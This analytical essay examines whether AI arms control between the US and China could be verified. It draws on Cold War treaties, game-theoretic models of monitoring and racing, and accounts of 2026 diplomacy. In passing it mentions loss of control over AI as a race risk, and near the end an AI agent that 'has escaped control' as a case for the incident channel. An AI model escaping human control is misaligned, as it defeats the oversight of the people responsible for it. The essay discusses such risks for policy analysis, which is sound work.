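Verification is useful only to governments that want an agreement. Hickey expects their incentives to vary across the stages of AI development, as they do for nuclear weapons, where states cooperate to track bomb material but compete over the weapons they deploy. The United States and China compete openly over chips, the AI input that is easiest to check, whereas they would cooperate over chips if AI followed the nuclear pattern.

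### Nine cases compared

The table lists the main Cold War cases alongside the stages of AI development. Warning time is how long a rival would have to react before a violation had a military effect.

| Case | Stage | Distinguishability | Integration | What a rival can check | Warning time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium under the NPT | Input | Low | Low | Declared stocks and plants, with inspectors | Days to weeks, if a country already has fuel and a plant | Inspections in countries without nuclear weapons |
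| Long-range missiles, 1972 | Deployment | High | Low | Silos, by satellite | Long, because silos are slow to build | Limits without inspectors |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Deployment | High, though a banned and a permitted missile looked alike | Higher than for long-range missiles | Bases and factory gates, with inspectors | Fairly long, because missiles need flight tests | Ban until 2019 |
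| Anti-satellite weapons, from 1978 | Deployment | Low | High | Tests that destroy satellites | Very short for spacecraft already in orbit | Failed talks, then an informal halt to tests |
| Chips and training runs | Input | Low to medium | High | Large sites and their power; the chips' work only with access | Days to months, depending on the cluster | No agreement; US export controls |
| Trained models | Model | Low, and falling as models improve | High | Abilities of the models that owners submit | Hours, if a little fine-tuning is enough | Voluntary tests |
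| Military software | System | Medium at best | High | Published contracts and approvals | Months if approval is slow, otherwise hours | Competition |
| Large armed drones | Deployment | High | High | Size, payload and numbers | As long as it takes to build or rebuild aircraft | Limits on exports only |
| Autonomous targeting in small drones | Deployment | Low | High | Very little before a battle | Minutes for each drone | Talks without a treaty |

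The Cold War rows only partly fit Hickey's description, because cooperation depended on whose programme an agreement restrained as well as on the stage. The United States and the Soviet Union limited deployed weapons, first launchers in 1972 and then a whole class of missiles in 1987. The inspections of nuclear material, however, apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The superpowers cooperated to keep bomb material away from others, but the NPT did not limit how much they made for themselves.

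The United States uses export controls to keep advanced chips away from China, though in theory the two countries might work together to keep them away from third countries. A full count of China's chips would help to verify a treaty, but American officials could also use it to judge how well their controls were working, so China has little reason to provide one.

### Enough assurance without too much exposure

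Arms control is rare, even though two rivals that made matching cuts could save money without changing the balance between them. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, roughly 2.2 per cent of world output. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, that each state fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state that meant to comply could let its rival's inspectors look wherever they liked.

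Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must meet two requirements that often conflict. It must reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes a state's own intelligence is good enough for the two sides to make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which has no inspectors, such as the naval treaties of the 1920s and SALT. An open deal, such as the INF Treaty, adds inspectors and is possible only if some level of access satisfies both requirements.

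This helps explain the nuclear half of Hickey's comparison. Making bomb material is easier to detect than building the bomb, which a state could do at any of several military bases and pass off as a test of conventional explosives. To enforce a ban on bomb-building, inspectors would have to visit those bases, where they would see much else. The nuclear deal with Iran therefore required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Training a large model differs from fine-tuning it in much the same way.

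Iraq shows how badly things can go when the two requirements conflict. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. They wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed the earlier programmes. The same office guarded Saddam, so inspections could also reveal how he was protected. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had something to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded. A government that kept inspectors out of its data centres to protect other secrets could face the same suspicion.

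Inspections can also expose weakness. Britain resisted them between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. One minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and officials feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to help it against Germany. A government with fewer working chips than its rivals believed might object to having them counted for similar reasons.

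The powers also failed to limit military aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from commercial to military production. For land vehicles, Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic solution to such problems, a ban on manufacturing any mechanised vehicle, including civilian ones. Inspectors would not have had to tell tanks from tractors, but the ban would have deprived the economy of tractors. A cap on all large training runs, whatever their purpose, would similarly spare inspectors from having to tell military from civilian AI, but it would also restrict civilian AI.

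How much an inspection would expose is partly a matter of opinion. During the INF talks, Soviet political leaders came to believe that their armed forces opposed inspections mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. They thought visits might embarrass the generals but would hardly affect the balance of power. The Americans also narrowed their demands. Both governments now thought the inspections were safe enough, even though the missiles had not changed.

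The Cold War cases support this theory, but some fit other explanations equally well. For example, Coe and Vaynman credited satellites for SALT's success, whereas Vaynman and Volpe later stressed that missiles were visibly separate from space rockets.

### When a deal is possible

A simplified version of the model shows how the two requirements decide the outcome. Let G be what a state gains from mutual restraint, T the extra it would gain by cheating undetected, d the probability that its rival detects the cheating, and E what it loses through exposure to monitoring. A state that complies gets G − E. A state that cheats gets G + T − E if nobody notices. If its rival does notice, the agreement ends and the cheat is left with −E. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

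G ≥ (1 − d)(G + T), or d ≥ T/(G + T).

The state must also gain more from the agreement than it loses through exposure, so G must be larger than E.

The next table applies both conditions to five possible agreements. The numbers are invented, with G set at 10 throughout, and only illustrate how differences between the stages could affect the result.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating, T | Detection needed | Detection without inspectors | Detection with inspectors | Cost of exposure to inspectors, E | Is a deal possible? |
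|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on large armed drones | 10 | 50% | 70% | Not needed | None | Yes, without inspectors |
| Declaration of large training runs | 15 | 60% | 40% | 80% | 7 | Yes, with inspectors |
| Limit on what models can do | 30 | 75% | 10% | 50% | 8 | No, too little assurance |
| Limit on military software | 30 | 75% | 10% | 80% | 20 | No, too much exposure |
| Ban on autonomous targeting in small drones | 40 | 80% | 10% | 60% | 15 | No, for both reasons |

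The deal on training runs leaves each state only 3 better off, so it could easily fail. It would collapse if the loss from exposure were 11 instead of 7, or if one government valued mutual restraint at 5 instead of 10. In the second case, inspectors could still detect enough cheating, since they would need to detect 75 per cent and could manage 80, but the government would lose more through exposure than it gained from restraint.

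This probably best explains the competition over chips. The United States sees its lead in chips as an advantage over China and gains little from giving it up, so G is low, and better monitoring cannot make up for that.

In Coe and Vaynman's full model, E depends on how the monitoring state uses what it learns, which may be to attack or to build more weapons. The two states make their choices repeatedly, and only the arming state can cheat, although an appendix shows that the main results still hold when both can. Somewhat surprisingly, if monitoring exposed only violations, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the states could add inspectors until they detected enough violations. This gives AI engineers a strong reason to work on methods that reveal only whether a state has complied.

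However, the result assumes that one state can compensate the other for its restraint by making concessions in their dispute. A concession on trade or territory seems unlikely to persuade a government to give up a lead in AI that it expects to be permanent.

### How a lasting lead changes the incentives

The gain from cheating depends on how long the resulting advantage would last. Suppose leaders came to believe that one secret training run could win a permanent lead, and T rose from 15 to 50. Inspectors would then have to detect 83 per cent of violations, but in the example they can detect only 80 per cent, so the deal on training runs would fail.

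*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race between two equal countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the AI, or war.

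Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the outcome depends on whether this increase is larger than the cost, c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the increase is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows each country's expected result when c is below 16 and when it is above 16.

| Choices | Results if c = 10 | Results if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
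| One keeps to the baseline, the other accelerates | 34 and 66 | 19 and 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 and 50 | 35 and 35 |

When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50, although they could each have had 60 by holding back. When the cost is 25, neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint can last. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still do the same, because it would otherwise get 19 instead of 35. Verification is most useful here, because each country will hold back if it knows the other is doing so.

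A lasting lead widens the gap between A and B. If the winner received 200 and the loser nothing, accelerating alone would add 40, so a loss of 25 would no longer deter anyone.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which a country can punish its rival for accelerating by accelerating in every later round. This works better while AGI seems far away. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect nine more rounds without it, but if the chance is 50 per cent, they can expect only one. Restraint would therefore become harder as leaders became convinced that AGI was close. The argument also holds only if countries earn more before AGI arrives when both go slowly than when both accelerate, which seems doubtful for a technology with large commercial rewards for speed.

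The study acknowledges that treating the countries as equal is a simplification. A leader and a follower have different interests. Suppose that accelerating alone would raise the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 90 per cent, and the follower's from 20 to 40 per cent. With the original benefits and a cost of 10, doing so would make the leader 2 worse off and the follower 6 better off. The leader would prefer both countries to go slowly, but the follower would not. The Soviet Union was in a similar position to the follower in 1964, when a freeze would have preserved the American lead in missiles.

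An agreement to share information can have the opposite effect, because the follower learns how far ahead the leader is. Daley thinks a country that expects to fall behind might welcome the warning, whereas a leader would have no incentive to accept monitoring if its lead could become permanent and decisive. Whether a country wants an agreement therefore depends on both what the agreement does and who is ahead.

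Some scholars doubt that a lead in AI could be decisive. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a country with AGI could not safely attack a rival that had nuclear weapons. The attacker could not rehearse a strike that had to destroy every weapon, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If leaders believed this, they would see less difference between winning and losing the race, and restraint would be easier. But they may not believe it, and Karl Mueller warns in his chapter that leaders will act on their beliefs even if those are wrong.

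### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides considered on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had proposed three a year, and the Americans were asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections to verify.

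Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Science alone could not have settled the matter, because governments had to decide how much a single test mattered. As a rough calculation, suppose there were 50 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors visited some at random. If one tremor was a nuclear test, three visits would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 50 and 81 per cent. Seven visits would be much better than three at exposing a large programme, but neither number would be likely to catch a single test.

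Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley summarises, describes how politicians used real technical doubts. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters replied that cheating this way would be hard and that a state would face severe consequences if caught. Both sides could cite evidence, but they could not use it to determine how much risk to accept.

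The parties to a limit on training runs would likewise have to agree on the smallest hidden run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly they must detect it, and with what probability. Someone who insisted that inspectors detect every hidden run might be worried about a real weakness or might want to prevent any agreement, and others could not tell which from the demand alone.

### How secrecy and doubt reinforce each other

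Daley argues that these political disputes worsen the conflict between monitoring and secrecy. When a government withholds records for fear of what a rival's AI could infer from them, politicians, officials and military officers who dislike the agreement can point to the resulting uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which gives the government even more reason to fear spying.

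In the earlier example, this could destroy a workable deal. Inspectors of training runs can detect 80 per cent of violations and need to detect only 60 per cent to deter cheating. Suppose one government withholds some records and detection falls to 65 per cent. A government would still lose by cheating, but opponents in the other country now warn that a third of violations would go unnoticed, and their legislature insists on 90 per cent detection. If the extra access raised the harm from exposure above 10, neither government would want the agreement, even though 65 per cent detection would have deterred both.

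Daley wants joint tests before negotiations, and he also proposes them as a partial remedy for this loop. Experts from both sides would agree in advance what kind of cheating to simulate, disclose who funded the work, have others repeat it, and publish the range of uncertainty. For sensitive methods, a trusted panel could release only its conclusions. These steps would make it harder to revive the same technical objection whenever an agreement was close, but only if both governments trusted the panel.

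Governments have sometimes escaped the loop. In the INF talks, fear of spying led the negotiators to accept less intrusive inspections instead of abandoning them. This required political leaders willing to overrule their own armed forces and accept that the other side might hide some violations.

### The case against AI arms control

Other critics think better inspections would not help because China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies did not. They also think China favours limits because it is behind in models and chips and would gain if others slowed down. They cite, as a sign of bad faith, a Chinese state-sponsored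 group that used Anthropic's coding tool for most of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, a few months after China had proposed a global plan for governing AI.

Some proponents of technology controls on China consider verification close to impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud services and expertise while advancing as fast as possible themselves. They cite estimates that these controls could preserve an advantage for five to ten years.

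Dodge and Hochberg's argument about purpose is strong and fits the evidence from trained models and military software. It is weaker against agreements that do not depend on purpose, such as a requirement to declare every large training run. Their own policy of denying China computing power also requires some of the information that they say inspectors could not get, because American officials must know where chips go and who rents them. They admit that enforcement is poor, and mention at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted American chips through cloud services. Export controls can still do some good if some chips get through, whereas a treaty might fail after one large violation, but officials would have to track the same chips in both cases.

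The history in the article is also weaker evidence against verification than the article suggests. According to the article, other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing. Better inspectors would not have helped, because the failure was in responding to the cheating rather than detecting it. The case therefore does not show that inspectors cannot detect violations.

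Even if China wants an agreement for its own advantage, the United States might also gain from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) lists advantage as one of three reasons why states negotiate, along with disarmament and stability. It finds that policymakers have usually pursued more than one at once, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

### The case for acting early

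Shaw and colleagues accept much of the sceptics' description of AI, but conclude that governments and developers should agree on restraint before armed forces come to depend on the technology. They expect far less room for restraint once nuclear planners have adopted a model or laboratories have built it into their biological work.

The Cold War cases give this argument some support. The superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit when satellites still had few uses, but failed to ban anti-satellite weapons as satellites became part of ordinary military operations. Suppliers agreed to limit exports of large drones long before companies began using drones widely. But a rule written too early may cover the wrong abilities, because nobody knows yet which ones will matter most.

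In April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where the three authors work, brought more than 100 experts from governments, laboratories, universities and AI companies to Pacific Grove in California. The organisers chose the location because scientists had met there in 1975 to discuss the still uncertain risks of genetic engineering. After the 2026 meeting, the organisers published seven principles, which include meaningful human control over the use of nuclear weapons and a duty for AI developers to help anticipate risks. Several leading AI companies and some governments have agreed that more work is needed, and the centre plans a second conference for April 2027.

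None of the seven principles sets a limit that an inspector could check, so they do little to reduce the fear that a rival will cheat. That matters least for rules a government would want to follow anyway, such as keeping its leaders in charge of nuclear weapons. A principle that developers should withhold a commercially valuable model is much more likely to need enforcement.

The two articles differ more on policy than on what inspectors can do. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny technology to its rivals, while Shaw and colleagues want shared standards. A government could do some of both by restricting chip exports to a rival while discussing nuclear command systems with it. The United States did something close to this in 2026.

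### Pacing proposals and diplomacy in 2026

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has urged its competitors to support a system of AI arms control, according to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Goldstein calls the idea unprecedented and thinks the company's rapid progress may make it necessary, though difficult to achieve. A slowdown would hurt Anthropic too, which makes its concern more believable. But Anthropic is also near the front of the race, so a company or country further back could suspect it of wanting to preserve its position.

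The American and Chinese governments began with talks on narrower subjects. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reported on 21 September that officials had discussed AI during trade negotiations. A few days later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

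In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had begun their AI dialogue and were setting up the channel for it. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Before leaving for China, he warned against illusions about how far the two countries differed on AI and said they would advance the dialogue at a summit in Shenzhen (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

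Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should keep AI under human control. These accounts describe the leaders' meeting but mention no separate session, so it is unclear whether the dialogue held the formal exchange due by November.

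The agreement is broader than the one Xi and President Joe Biden reached in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent's summary does not define a major military action, and neither government announced a way to check the other's compliance.

None of these subjects requires either country to let the other inspect anything. A government that warns its rival about an AI agent that has escaped control chooses what to reveal, and the warning may prevent the rival from mistaking the incident for an attack. A government can also explain how it tests models without handing over the results. So far, the two countries have cooperated where they needed little verification, but not at the stage where verification would be easiest. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the United States would still restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.
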